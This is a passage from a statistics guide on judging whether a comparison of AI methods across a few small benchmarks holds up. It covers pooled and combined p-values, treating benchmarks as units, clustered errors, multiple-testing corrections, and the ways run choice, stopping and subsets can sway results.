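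Every discordant pair has the same weight in the pooled test, so benchmarks with many discordant pairs dominate. Benchmark E supplies five of the 15 pairs, while A and F supply one each. F has seven tasks, but the methods tie on six of them, so F has no more influence than A, which has four. Differences in opposite directions can also cancel. If the new method won 5–0 on one benchmark and lost 0–5 on another, the pooled count would be 5–5, although the methods might differ greatly on both.

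### Combining one p-value from each benchmark

Fisher's method starts with a separate p-value for each benchmark. For k benchmarks, its statistic is

X² = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ)

Small p-values make X² large. X² follows a chi-square distribution with 2k degrees of freedom if the global null hypothesis is true, the benchmarks are independent, and each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

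The exact paired tests on the six invented benchmarks gave p-values of 1, 1, 0.5, 1, 0.0625 and 1, so X² is 6.93. A chi-square variable with 12 degrees of freedom exceeds 6.93 about 86% of the time, so the combined p-value is 0.86.

This figure is misleading because p-values from a handful of discordant pairs can take only a few values. Benchmarks A and F have one discordant pair each, and a single pair gives p = 1 whichever method wins it. These two benchmarks therefore always add 0 to X², but under the chi-square distribution each would add 2 on average. The other four benchmarks also add less than 2 on average. If the methods were equally good, X² would average about 3.0 with these numbers of discordant pairs, so the observed 6.93 is high for data like these, even though it looks low against the chi-square distribution's mean of 12.

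With only 15 discordant pairs, the analyst can count all 32,768 possible outcomes instead of using the chi-square distribution. X² is at least 6.93 in 8.4% of these outcomes, so the correct p-value for Fisher's statistic is 0.084.

A full count becomes impractical when there are many tests, so Contador and Wu (2025), in *Optimal Adjustment and Combination of Independent Discrete p-Values*, offer an approximation. Each possible p-value stands for a range of values a continuous test could have given, and they replace its term in X² with the term's average over that range. This restores the correct mean, but the variance is still too small, so they also replace the chi-square distribution with a gamma distribution of matching variance. For the invented data, the variance is 10.3 instead of 24, and the adjusted p-value is about 0.07, close to the exact 0.084.

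In *Meta-analysis of mid-p-values*, Rubin-Delanchy, Heard and Lawson (2015) combine mid-p-values instead of ordinary p-values. They tried this on connection records from about 18,000 computers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, including one that a security team had used in a test attack. Fisher's method ranked that computer joint 8,118th for suspicious behaviour with ordinary p-values and second with mid-p-values.

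Mid-p-values need care when there are only six benchmarks. On the invented data, Fisher's method with one-sided mid-p-values and the chi-square distribution gives a combined p-value of 0.049. But Rubin-Delanchy and colleagues show that this calculation is safe only for a large number of identically distributed tests. The tightest bound they prove for small numbers of tests gives 0.22.

Two-sided p-values also discard the direction of each result, so a benchmark that the baseline won 5–0 would add as much to X² as E does. One-sided p-values keep the direction. With them, Fisher's method gives 0.29 from the chi-square distribution and 0.0075 from the full count, while the pooled test gives 0.018. The full count gives a smaller p-value than pooling because Fisher's statistic is larger when wins are concentrated on one benchmark, as they are on E. An analyst who tried all these variants could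 report p-values ranging from 0.0075 to 0.86 from the same 15 discordant pairs, so readers have reason to check whether the test was chosen before the results were known.

Stouffer's method converts each p-value into a position on the normal curve and adds these up:

Z = ( Φ⁻¹(1 − p₁) + … + Φ⁻¹(1 − pₖ) ) / √k

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The null hypothesis and the unit of analysis are the same as for Fisher's method. A p-value of exactly 1 corresponds to minus infinity, so a single one makes the combined p-value 1, however strong the other results are. The invented data have four. With one-sided p-values, Z is 0.57 and the combined p-value is 0.29. Even then, the method would break down if the new method lost every discordant pair on some benchmark, because the one-sided p-value there would also be 1.

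With continuous p-values, the choice between Fisher's and Stouffer's methods depends on the kind of effect the analyst expects. *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (2017) describes Fisher's method as especially sensitive to the smallest p-value, so it suits a large effect on one or two benchmarks. Stouffer's method gives more weight to moderate evidence on many benchmarks. No combination rule is best in general. *Tables with Critical Values for the Meta-Analysis of Genuine and Fake p-Values* (2024) cites Birnbaum's 1954 proof that every monotone rule, meaning one whose result never gets weaker when an individual p-value shrinks, is the most powerful against some alternative.

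### Treating each benchmark as one observation

Demšar's paper is about comparing machine-learning algorithms over several data sets, and its tests use one score difference from each data set. The sample size is therefore the number of data sets, regardless of how many examples each contains. In the invented study it is six. The six gains, in percentage points, are:

| Benchmark (invented) | Gain | Rank by size |
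|---|---|---|
| A | +25 | 4 |
| B | +20 | 3 |
| C | +40 | 5 |
| D | −17 | 2 |
| E | +71 | 6 |
| F | +14 | 1 |

The paired t-test divides the average gain d̄ by its standard error, where s is the standard deviation of the gains:

t = d̄ / (s/√k)

The average gain is 25.7 points and the standard deviation is 29.2, so t is 2.16. With five degrees of freedom, this gives p = 0.084 and a 95% confidence interval from −5 to +56 points. The t-test therefore does not establish that there is any gain on benchmarks of this kind. The pooled test gives a significant result because it does not account for the spread between benchmarks.

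Demšar considers the t-test unsafe for this purpose. The test assumes that a gain of ten points means the same on every data set and that the gains follow a bell curve, which can't be checked with only six gains. An unusually large gain also increases the standard deviation, which can make the result less significant. If the new method had gained 43 points on E instead of 71, its average gain would have been smaller, but the p-value would have fallen from 0.084 to 0.063.

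For comparing two algorithms, Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Its statistic T is the smaller of two sums, the ranks of the positive gains (R₊) and those of the negative gains (R₋):

T = min(R₊, R₋)

In the invented data, only D has a negative gain, so R₋ is 2 and R₊ is 19. If positive and negative gains were equally likely at every rank, all 64 patterns of signs would be equally likely. The smaller sum is 2 or less in six of them, so p = 6/64 = 0.094.

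The sign test uses only the number of benchmarks that each method wins. The new method wins five and loses one, and six fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly with probability 14/64, or 0.22. This p-value is higher because the sign test doesn't depend on the sizes of the differences, and the one loss was small while the largest win was very large.

The Wilcoxon and sign tests have the same minimum p-value for a handful of benchmarks as for a handful of tasks, so with six benchmarks one method has to win all six to reach significance. The table of critical values for the sign test in Demšar's paper counts five wins out of five and seven out of eight as significant at the 0.05 level, but their exact two-sided p-values are 0.0625 and 0.070. The table seems to rely on a normal approximation, which gives p-values that are too low for so few benchmarks.

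Demšar also assumes that the score on each data set reliably estimates performance there, but a success rate from four to seven tasks, each run once, does not. The noise in those scores adds to the spread of the gains, which makes the tests less likely to detect a real difference.

The choice of unit can change the conclusion of a large study too. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should LLMs Reason?*, built a router that decides, question by question, whether an LLM should reason step by step or use a cheaper way of answering. They compared it with always reasoning step by step on 15 benchmarks with 23,061 questions in total. For one small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, they report two analyses of the same comparison, using the router without its fallback answer:

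| Unit of analysis | Difference in accuracy | Test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question (23,061) | −1.32 points | Bootstrap | 0.001 |
| Benchmark (15) | −0.88 points | Paired permutation test | 0.13 |

The estimates differ because the question-level analysis gives large benchmarks more weight, while the benchmark-level analysis counts all 15 equally. The p-values differ mainly because the benchmark-level test allows for variation in the accuracy difference across benchmarks. The low p-value is good evidence that the router loses some accuracy on a mixture of questions like this one, but much weaker evidence that it would lose accuracy on a sixteenth benchmark.

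Xia and colleagues found a similar disagreement for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the loss was significant over questions but not over benchmarks (p = 0.54). For the other two models in this analysis, the loss was significant over both. Xia and colleagues deserve credit for reporting both results, because either one alone would have given readers a different impression of the first two models.

### What rejecting the global null hypothesis leaves open

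If the global null hypothesis is false, the methods differ on at least one benchmark. Authors often want to claim more, for example that the new method is better "across benchmarks".

Suppose five benchmarks, large enough for p-values to take almost any value, give 0.0005, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Fisher's method gives X² = 18.8 with ten degrees of freedom and a combined p-value of 0.043. An author could truthfully write that the result is "significant over five benchmarks", although only one of the five is significant on its own. Stouffer's method gives 0.23 for the same p-values, because the four weak results offset the strong one.

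Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, make this objection to the global null hypothesis: rejecting it gives no evidence that a result is consistent. They propose testing whether one algorithm is better on at least u of N data sets, using a method by Benjamini and Heller. To do this with Fisher's method, the analyst sets aside the u − 1 smallest p-values and combines the rest:

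p(u) = P( χ² ≥ −2 × the sum of ln p over the N − u + 1 largest p-values )

where χ² has 2(N − u + 1) degrees of freedom. In the example, testing for an effect on at least two benchmarks means leaving out the 0.0005. The other four p-values combine to 0.89, so the data support an effect on one benchmark and no more.

The same procedure can reveal a consistent advantage that separate tests miss. Dror and colleagues compared two programs that analyse sentence structure, Mate and Redshift, on seven genres of English text. Mate scored higher on all seven, but only two of the p-values were below 0.05, and the other five were between 0.08 and 0.17. Fisher's version supports the claim that Mate is better on at least five of the seven genres, but does not identify which five. A stricter version, which does not assume that the data sets are independent, supports only the claim that Mate is better on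 at least one.

Rejecting the global null hypothesis also does not show how large the difference is. On thousands of tasks, a gain of half a point could produce a very small p-value. The new method could still be worse on some benchmarks. In the invented data, the pooled test is significant even though the baseline did better on benchmark D.

A significant t-test on the gains would support a different claim, that the average gain over benchmarks like these is above zero. This requires the benchmarks to resemble a random sample from some wider group. Researchers usually choose benchmarks that are popular, affordable or suited to the new method, so that group is often hard to define.

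### Counting repeated runs as independent

Some studies run each task several times and treat every run as a separate observation. Suppose the invented study had run both methods five times on each task, and every repetition had given the same result as the first. The totals would be 60 wins to 15, and the pooled test would give a p-value of about 0.0000002 instead of 0.035, even though the repetitions would have added no evidence about other tasks.

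Real repetitions vary, so they do add some information. How much depends on the within-task correlation ρ, which measures how similar two results from the same task are compared with results from different tasks. If m tasks have k runs each, the results are worth about as much as

n_eff = m × k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent observations. Six tasks with five runs each give 30 results. With a within-task correlation of 0.6, the denominator is 3.4 and the 30 results are worth about nine independent ones. More runs would barely help, since even an unlimited number of runs on these six tasks would be worth only ten independent observations.

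An analyst who treats the 30 results as independent gets a standard error that is too small by a factor of √3.4, or about 1.8. Under the normal approximation, this raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 29%. Averaging the runs within each task before computing the standard error avoids this problem.

Clustered standard errors are a more general solution. They allow for related observations, called clusters, such as several runs of one task or several questions about one passage. For paired differences d, with i and j numbering the observations within a cluster c, Miller gives the formula

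SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j (d_ic − d̄)(d_jc − d̄) )

To calculate the standard error, the analyst adds up the deviations from the overall mean within each cluster, squares each cluster's total, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of observations. If deviations within a cluster tend to have the same sign, their total is large and so is the standard error.

Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for the scores of real Anthropic models on three benchmarks with related questions:

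| Benchmark | What forms a cluster | Clustered SE | Naive SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about one passage | 1.34 | 0.44 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | One question in several languages | 1.62 | 0.86 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | Questions about one passage | 0.51 | 0.46 | 1.10 |

The 9,622 questions in DROP provide only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The correction for RACE-H is small, so the size of the correction varies between benchmarks, and analysts have to calculate it from their own data.

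Standard errors can also be clustered by benchmark. In the invented data, this raises the standard error of the 26-point gain from 10.6 points to 12.4. With only six clusters, the clustered standard error is a rough estimate, and the p-value depends on the reference distribution used. The normal curve gives p = 0.033, while a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom gives 0.087, almost the same as the p-value from the t-test on the six gains. Software that uses the normal curve by default will therefore overstate the evidence from six benchmarks.

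Dependence between benchmarks also makes Fisher's method unreliable. Dror and colleagues simulated 100 data sets with no real differences and divided 66 of them into two groups, with positively correlated test results within each group. Fisher's method falsely indicated an effect on at least one data set in 23% of the simulations instead of the intended 5%. Results on two agent benchmarks built from the same software repositories might well be correlated in this way.

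Runs are the right unit of analysis when the claim concerns one particular task. In *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, Le, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked 1,538 programming tasks, each with a standard solution and a supposedly faster one. They ran both solutions 30 times on every task and tested each task separately. The question was whether one given program runs faster than another, so each run counted as a separate observation.

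Only 94 of the supposedly faster solutions (6.1%) were significantly faster. With a 5% threshold, luck alone would produce about 38 such results if the tests were two-sided and 77 if they were one-sided.

### When pooling is the right choice

The pooled test suits a claim about the average over a fixed set of tasks. For example, a company may care only about the 34 kinds of request its customers send, or a research group may want to know whether a change improved its agent on its usual test suite. Neither needs to generalise to other benchmarks, so variation between benchmarks adds no uncertainty, and what remains comes from luck in individual runs. With one run per task, the pooled test tests whether that luck could explain a split of 12 to 3 if both methods had the same chance of success on every task.

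The pooled p-value also has a practical advantage. As Kübler and colleagues point out, it stays the same however the tasks are divided into benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two, or merging two into one, can change the results of Fisher's method and the tests on gains.

Pooling is also the most powerful option when a change affects all benchmarks in the same way. Kübler and colleagues simulated comparisons on one to 20 benchmarks, each with 500 to 10,000 questions, and had the two models disagree on 10% of the questions. When the modified model lost 52% of the disagreements on every benchmark, the pooled test detected this most often. When it lost 58% on one benchmark and 50% on the others, a "max drop" test did best, and pooling had less power because the unaffected benchmarks added only noise. Fisher's method came between the two in both cases.

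The max drop test looks for the benchmark with the strongest evidence of a loss. For each benchmark with b losses and c wins, it computes

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and takes the largest value. It then simulates fair coin tosses for all the discordant pairs on all the benchmarks, many times over, and the p-value is the share of simulations whose largest z is at least as high. This allows for the fact that the analyst picked the most extreme benchmark.

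The largest-gain test in the first table of this section uses the same procedure in both directions. On the invented data, the largest z is 2.24, from E's five wins and no losses. No other benchmark has enough discordant pairs to reach that value, so the p-value is E's own, 0.0625. The invented study has far fewer discordant pairs per benchmark than the simulated ones, where even the smallest benchmark had around 50. The simulations are a good guide to which test suits which kind of effect, but they provide little information about any test's power with five or fewer pairs.

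A pooled p-value can miss a drop on a single benchmark. Kübler and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a version whose weights were compressed to 8 bits, using six benchmarks with about 25,000 questions. Over all questions, the original model won 577 disagreements and the compressed one won 549, which gives a pooled p-value of 0.21. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the original won 17 to 4. The max drop test and Fisher's method both gave p-values of about 0.013. Someone who uses the model for a broad mixture of questions could reasonably rely on the pooled result, but someone who needs it for science questions should look at GPQA separately.

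Kübler and colleagues run all three tests and flag a model if any of them gives a p-value below 0.05. They acknowledge that this could raise the false-positive rate to as much as 15%, although it was lower in their simulations. The rate can rise in the same way when researchers try several aggregate tests and report only the smallest p-value.

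## Checking whether the result survives a change of benchmark, run or analysis

The result of a small comparison can depend on the aggregate test, which benchmarks the authors included, which run they reported and when they stopped testing. Readers can check the influence of each benchmark from the counts in a results table, but for the rest they have to rely on what the authors disclose.

### The difference on each benchmark

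The first thing to look for is the gain on each benchmark, with an interval. If a paper gives the number of discordant pairs that each method wins, readers can calculate the interval themselves. The Bonett–Price interval adds one imaginary win for each method. With b wins for the new method and c for the baseline on n tasks, it is

p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 × √( (p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / (n + 2) )

where p₁ = (b + 1)/(n + 2) and p₂ = (c + 1)/(n + 2). The imaginary wins pull the estimate towards zero, so the interval is not centred on the observed gain.

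| Benchmark (invented) | Wins–losses for new method | Gain (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–0 | +25 | −38 to +72 |
| B | 2–1 | +20 | −47 to +76 |
| C | 2–0 | +40 | −23 to +80 |
| D | 1–2 | −17 | −67 to +42 |
| E | 5–0 | +71 | +11 to +100 |
| F | 1–0 | +14 | −26 to +48 |
| All | 12–3 | +26 | +4 to +46 |

The baseline did better on D by a single task, so it would be false to say that the new method won on every benchmark in this invented example. But even if the true rates on every benchmark matched the pooled data, with the new method alone solving 35% of tasks and the baseline alone solving 9%, the baseline would come out ahead on at least one of the six benchmarks in about 40% of studies. All six intervals include the overall gain of 26 points, so the data are compatible with the same true gain on every benchmark.

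E's interval excludes zero even though its exact p-value is 0.0625. The interval is approximate, so with only seven tasks it is safer to rely on the exact test.

Even in larger studies, an overall average can hide large changes in individual fields. Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, tested whether GPT-5.2 solves science problems better after seeing ten examples with answers. They wrote 12 tasks in each of five fields and ran every task 50 times with the examples and 50 times without. Overall accuracy fell by only 1.4 points with the examples, but it fell by 15.7 points in economics and rose by 13.3 in geoscience.

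### Leaving out one benchmark at a time

The next check repeats the aggregate test with each benchmark removed in turn. For the invented data and the pooled exact test, this gives:

| Benchmark left out (invented) | Wins–losses on the rest | Gain on the rest (points) | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12–3 | +26 | 0.035 |
| A | 11–3 | +27 | 0.057 |
| B | 10–2 | +28 | 0.039 |
| C | 10–3 | +24 | 0.092 |
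| D | 11–1 | +36 | 0.006 |
| E | 7–3 | +15 | 0.34 |
| F | 11–3 | +30 | 0.057 |

Without benchmark E, the new method wins seven discordant pairs and loses three, and the p-value rises to 0.34. Smaller samples tend to give higher p-values, so the change in the gain is a better guide to how much the result depends on E. The gain falls from 26 points to 15, with an interval from −9 to +37, so the evidence for a gain outside E is weak. Some of the fall was inevitable, because E has the largest gain and leaving out the best benchmark always lowers the average, even when the true gain is the same on every benchmark.

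The significance of the invented result depends on the outcome of a single run. If any one of the 12 tasks that only the new method solved had ended in a tie, the p-value would be 0.057. Leaving out either A or F also moves the p-value above 0.05, though each supplies only one discordant pair.

Leaving out D has the opposite effect. Authors who ran all six benchmarks but published only the five that favoured the new method could report p = 0.006, and readers could not tell from the paper that a benchmark was missing.

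Results from much larger data sets can also depend on a few observations. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) examined platforms that rank models by asking people or AI judges which of two answers is better. In the worst case, removing as little as 0.003% of the comparisons could change which model came first. How easily a ranking changes depends on the gap between the models' scores.

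Some papers publish these checks. *Safety-Flag* (2026), which ranks five AI content moderators on seven benchmarks, recomputes its rankings leaving out one benchmark at a time, and again using fewer items per benchmark. With 50 items per benchmark, the ranking on its main accuracy measure was identical to the full ranking in 92% of 200 random draws.

Jang and colleagues applied the same idea to tasks, leaving out the two most extreme ones in each field. The loss in economics shrank from 15.7 points to 9.2, and the gain in geoscience from 13.3 to 4.6. Both effects kept their direction, but two of the 12 geoscience tasks account for most of the gain there.

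### Testing whether the benchmarks differ

Cochran's Q tests whether the gains on different benchmarks vary more than chance would explain. It is

Q = Σ wᵢ (dᵢ − d̄)²

where dᵢ is the gain on benchmark i, wᵢ is one divided by the square of that gain's standard error, and d̄ is the average gain using these weights. If the true gain is the same on all k benchmarks, Q approximately follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom.

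A related statistic, I², estimates how much of the variation in the observed gains reflects real differences between benchmarks instead of sampling noise:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

If this is negative, analysts report it as zero.

On six very small benchmarks, the answer depends on how the analyst estimates the standard errors:

| Test (invented data) | Q | I² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q, usual standard errors | 10.4 | 52% | 0.064 |
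| Q, Bonett–Price estimates and standard errors | 4.2 | 0% | 0.52 |
| Exact test on the discordant pairs | – | – | 0.25 |

The usual standard errors make F look like the most precise benchmark because the methods differ on only one of its seven tasks. F therefore gets 37% of the total weight. The Bonett–Price adjustment reduces this problem.

The exact test uses no standard errors. The baseline's three wins could fall among the 15 discordant pairs in 455 ways. In 112 of these, the split across benchmarks is no more probable than the observed one, so p = 112/455, or about 0.25.

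None of the three p-values is below 0.05, but this is poor evidence that the new method works equally well on all the benchmarks. Suppose that the standard error on each of six benchmarks is 25 points, which is typical of the invented data, and that the true gains follow a bell curve. The chance that Q is significant then depends on how widely the true gains vary:

| Standard deviation of the true gains | Chance that Q is significant |
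|---|---|
| 10 points | 9% |
| 25 points | 35% |
| 50 points | 82% |

If the gain averages 26 points with a standard deviation of 25 across benchmarks, the new method would be worse than the baseline on about one benchmark in seven. The Q test would fail to detect variation this large in about two studies out of three. An estimated I² of zero doesn't rule it out either. With six equally precise benchmarks, a Q of 4.2 gives an estimate of zero but is compatible with any true I² from zero to about 80%.

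These statistics are more useful when each unit has plenty of data. Jang and colleagues first compared 600 pairs of trials in chemistry and found a loss of 6.2 points (p = 0.007). They then treated each of the 12 tasks as a separate study in a random-effects meta-analysis, which allows for real differences between tasks as well as chance. This gave an estimated loss of 5.3 points (p = 0.24) and an I² of 95%.

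The reason is that changes on individual chemistry tasks ranged from a loss of 56 points to a gain of 66. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce changes that large with 50 trials per condition. The loss in economics survived the same analysis, at 12.8 points with an interval from 6.6 to 19.0.

### Correcting for the number of benchmarks tested

Authors may also want to name the benchmarks on which their method is better, which takes a separate test for each benchmark. With six independent tests, each with a false-positive rate of exactly 5%, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

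Dror and colleagues recommend Holm's procedure for this purpose. The analyst sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05/N, the next with 0.05/(N − 1), and so on. The analyst stops at the first p-value above its threshold and counts only the earlier ones as significant. This keeps the chance of making even one false claim at 5% or less, whether or not the benchmarks are independent.

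In the invented data, E has the smallest p-value, 0.0625. Multiplying it by six gives a corrected p-value of 0.375, and the other five corrected p-values are 1.

No result could have passed, because the first threshold for six benchmarks is 0.0083 and even seven wins out of seven give p = 0.016. A benchmark would need at least eight tasks, and with exactly eight, the same method would have to win them all (p = 0.0078). A paper that reports a significant gain on one of six such small benchmarks has therefore either skipped the correction or used a different test.

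With enough data, Holm's procedure can confirm reversals as well as gains. Dror and colleagues reanalysed a comparison of two programs that label words by part of speech in 23 languages. Eleven p-values were below 0.05, and six remained significant after the correction. Among those six languages, one program was better in Hungarian, Chinese and Czech, and the other in Tamil, Basque and Indonesian. This is strong evidence that the better choice depends on the language.

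The correction applies to claims about individual benchmarks. An aggregate test needs none if it is the only test the authors planned.

### Which patterns are evidence of instability

On benchmarks this small, even a method that works well everywhere would produce a series of non-significant results. A reader should therefore not reject the invented paper just because none of its six benchmarks gives a significant result.

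The size and direction of the gains are more informative. If an overall gain mostly disappears without one benchmark, that is a reason to limit the claim, and this is partly true of the invented result because of E. A reversal matters if its interval excludes zero, especially after a correction for the number of benchmarks, but D's interval is not close to excluding zero.

Reversals are also convincing when they recur in new data. Jang and colleagues repeated their experiment with three more models:

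| Field | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | −15.7 | −6.9 | −10.3 | −6.4 |
| Chemistry | −6.2 | −3.9 | +5.3 | −1.2 |
| Geoscience | +13.3 | +15.3 | +18.3 | +10.0 |

The examples reduced accuracy in economics and raised it in geoscience for all four models, while the direction in chemistry varied. This agreement shows that the pattern holds across models, but all four attempted the same 60 kinds of problem, so it may not hold for other economics or geoscience problems.

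### Which run the authors report

Ding, Rodríguez Méndez and Omran (2026), in *Reading Between the Citations*, built a system that extracts what researchers write about the papers they cite. It can summarise how other researchers have received a given paper. They compared its summaries of ten papers with those of a standard system that retrieves relevant passages of text. GPT-4o judged each pair of summaries four times on five qualities, with the order swapped in half of the judgments.

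They carried out this evaluation three times. On "information density", the results were:

| Run | Wins | Losses | Ties | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 0.070 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0.180 |

The new system was ahead in all three runs, but only one p-value was below 0.05. The difference between the p-values of 0.070 and 0.022 comes from two verdicts that changed between a win and a tie.

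An appendix names run 2 as the one to report, mainly because the judge's repeated verdicts agreed most often in that run. This criterion is related to the p-value, because the agreement measure counts a pair only if all four judgments favour the same system. Agreement therefore tends to be higher in runs with few ties, which leave more wins and losses to test. Even run 2's result would not be significant after Holm's correction for the five qualities, which raises its p-value from 0.022 to 0.11.

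The main text instead pools the runs and reports 23 wins and three losses (p = 0.0001), although the losses in the appendix add up to four. Pooling treats 30 verdicts on ten papers as independent, and Ding and colleagues argue against it in their own appendix.

Their disclosure is still more useful than a single p-value, because it shows readers that the direction was stable but the significance varied. In a second evaluation, on 15 questions, even the direction of the conciseness result changed. The new system lost 1–6 and 1–4 in the first two runs and won 8–5 in the third.

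### When the researchers stop

Researchers who look at their results as they go can stop when the p-value is favourable. Suppose the invented authors had run their benchmarks in alphabetical order and applied the pooled test after each one:

| Benchmarks completed (invented) | Wins–losses so far | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1–0 | 1 |
| A and B | 3–1 | 0.63 |
| A to C | 5–1 | 0.22 |
| A to D | 6–3 | 0.51 |
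| A to E | 11–3 | 0.057 |
| A to F | 12–3 | 0.035 |

They would have been tempted to add another benchmark after a p-value of 0.057, and to stop after one of 0.035. Each extra look at the data adds another chance of a false positive. With large samples and equally spaced looks, testing at the 5% level twice gives an overall false-positive rate of about 8%, and five times about 14%. Exact tests on a few pairs start from a lower false-positive rate, but repeated looks raise it in the same way.

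Continuing can also remove an apparent gain. Renor (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, studied a small coding agent that loses earlier findings when its software shortens a long conversation. The treatment put the agent's last finding back in front of it after each shortening. Renor planned to use 48 tasks, then decided after seeing the result to add 50 more:

| Tasks | Solved with reminder | Solved without | Discordant pairs | Difference (95% interval) | p-value |
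|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 48 | 29 | 25 | 5–1 | +8.3 (−2.1 to +18.3) | 0.22 |
| Next 50 | 18 | 23 | 1–6 | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.7) | 0.125 |
| All 98 | 47 | 48 | 6–7 | −1.0 (−8.3 to +6.3) | 1 |

A paper that stopped after 48 tasks might have called the eight-point gain "encouraging". Renor fixed the analysis of the extra tasks before running them, reported their results separately, and treated the combined result as secondary. These steps matter more than the decision to continue, because they prevent the author from choosing among the three results afterwards.

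The two sets of tasks may really differ. Fisher's exact test on the discordant pairs gives p = 0.029, but Renor had not planned a test for this difference. Running one now is prompted by seeing that the signs differ, so the result only suggests something to investigate. The extra tasks ran on different hardware and came from a different mix of software repositories, and either could have affected the results.

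### Which measure and which subset the authors test

Renor also ran 23 tests that were not part of the original plan, and lists them all. Seven measures, most of them about how often the agent repeated earlier actions, each have three p-values. One is for all 48 original tasks, and the others are for the two computing services that ran 16 and 32 of them. Two further tests use the 16 tasks only. The p-values below are for the four measures with at least one result under 0.05:

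| Measure | All 48 tasks | Modal (16 tasks) | Kaggle (32 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats per shortening of the conversation* | 0.233 | 0.251 | 0.029 |
| Repeats per action | 0.060 | 1.000 | 0.021 |
| Repeats per action* | 0.135 | 0.922 | 0.042 |
| Shortenings per task | 0.090 | 0.032 | 0.548 |

*Excludes patches that the agent submitted again after a successful submission.

A paper could have claimed that reminders reduce repetition if it reported only the Kaggle tasks, or that they make the software shorten conversations more often if it reported only the Modal tasks. No test on all 48 tasks gave a p-value below 0.05, and none of the 23 tests would be significant after a Bonferroni correction, which requires p < 0.0022 (0.05/23).

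The smallest of the 23 p-values, 0.0088, came from one of the extra Modal tests. The agent's private reasoning leaked into its output in six of 16 runs with the reminder and in none of the runs without it. Before looking at the reminder runs on Kaggle, Renor wrote down this difference as a hypothesis to test there. On Kaggle, the leak appeared in five of 32 runs in each condition. Testing a surprising subset result on separate data is far more informative than correcting its p-value.

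The scoring rule can also change a conclusion. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) compared successive OpenAI models on 900 problems, with 50 attempts per model on each. On IFBench, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under the strict rule. Under the loose rule, which ignores some superficial formatting, it scored only 0.04 points lower. The strict score matters for software that needs an exact format, but a human reader might not notice any decline. Authors who choose the rule after seeing both scores can report whichever conclusion they prefer.

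The choice of baseline has a similar effect. Ding and colleagues found that their system beat the standard system 14–6 on the diversity of sources, counting all three runs. It lost to GraphRAG, a more expensive system that organises the whole collection of papers in advance. That comparison used only six papers, but GraphRAG won on all six (p = 0.031).

### Gains and losses within one benchmark

A benchmark's average can hide opposite changes in its individual tasks, just as an overall average can hide differences between benchmarks. Xu and Wu classed a problem as reliably changed if the model's success rate on it moved by at least 20 points and the change was significant after a correction for multiple tests. They examined three model updates on three benchmarks, and all nine combinations contained reliable changes in both directions. Four of them were:

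| Update | Benchmark | Change in average | Problems improved | Problems worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | IFBench | −2.0 points | 10.7% | 13.3% |

Chance is not a plausible explanation for the reliable changes, because when Xu and Wu shuffled the model labels 1,000 times and repeated the classification, at least 95% of the shuffles produced none. But the shares would probably be lower on many other benchmarks, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the models.

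Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, found a similar pattern in smaller models that answered each of 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. Llama 3.1's average accuracy was 1.6 points higher than Llama 3's. It did reliably better on 11.0% of questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. Qwen 3's average was 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's, and it did reliably better on 15.3% of questions and reliably worse on 12.7%. Llama 3.1 did worse than its predecessor in physics and better in law, while Qwen 3 did the reverse.

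This evidence is weaker than Xu and Wu's. Cacioli used a method from clinical psychology that applies one average measure of noise to every question, although answers vary most on questions a model gets right about half the time. If both versions of a model have a 50% success rate on a question, their scores over ten attempts each will differ enough to count as a "reliable" change about half the time. Many of the measured changes were much larger than this threshold, so noise is unlikely to explain them all. But the number of worsened questions for Qwen (254) was below 299, the cutoff for the top 5% of results when Cacioli shuffled the version labels.

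When changes are mixed like this, the result of a small study can depend on which tasks it includes. Xu and Wu's largest benchmark, SuperGPQA, includes four questions on military science. Average accuracy on them fell by 27.5 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, while accuracy on the whole benchmark rose by 2.3 points. Even with 50 attempts per question, four questions are a poor measure of accuracy on military science in general.

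Random selection does not solve the problem when the sample is this small. On Omni-MATH hard, GPT-5.5 scored 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 over 100 problems. Five of those problems drawn at random would have had a 26% chance of including none where the result reliably changed, and a 13% chance of including more where it worsened than where it improved.

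## Measuring how much identical runs differ

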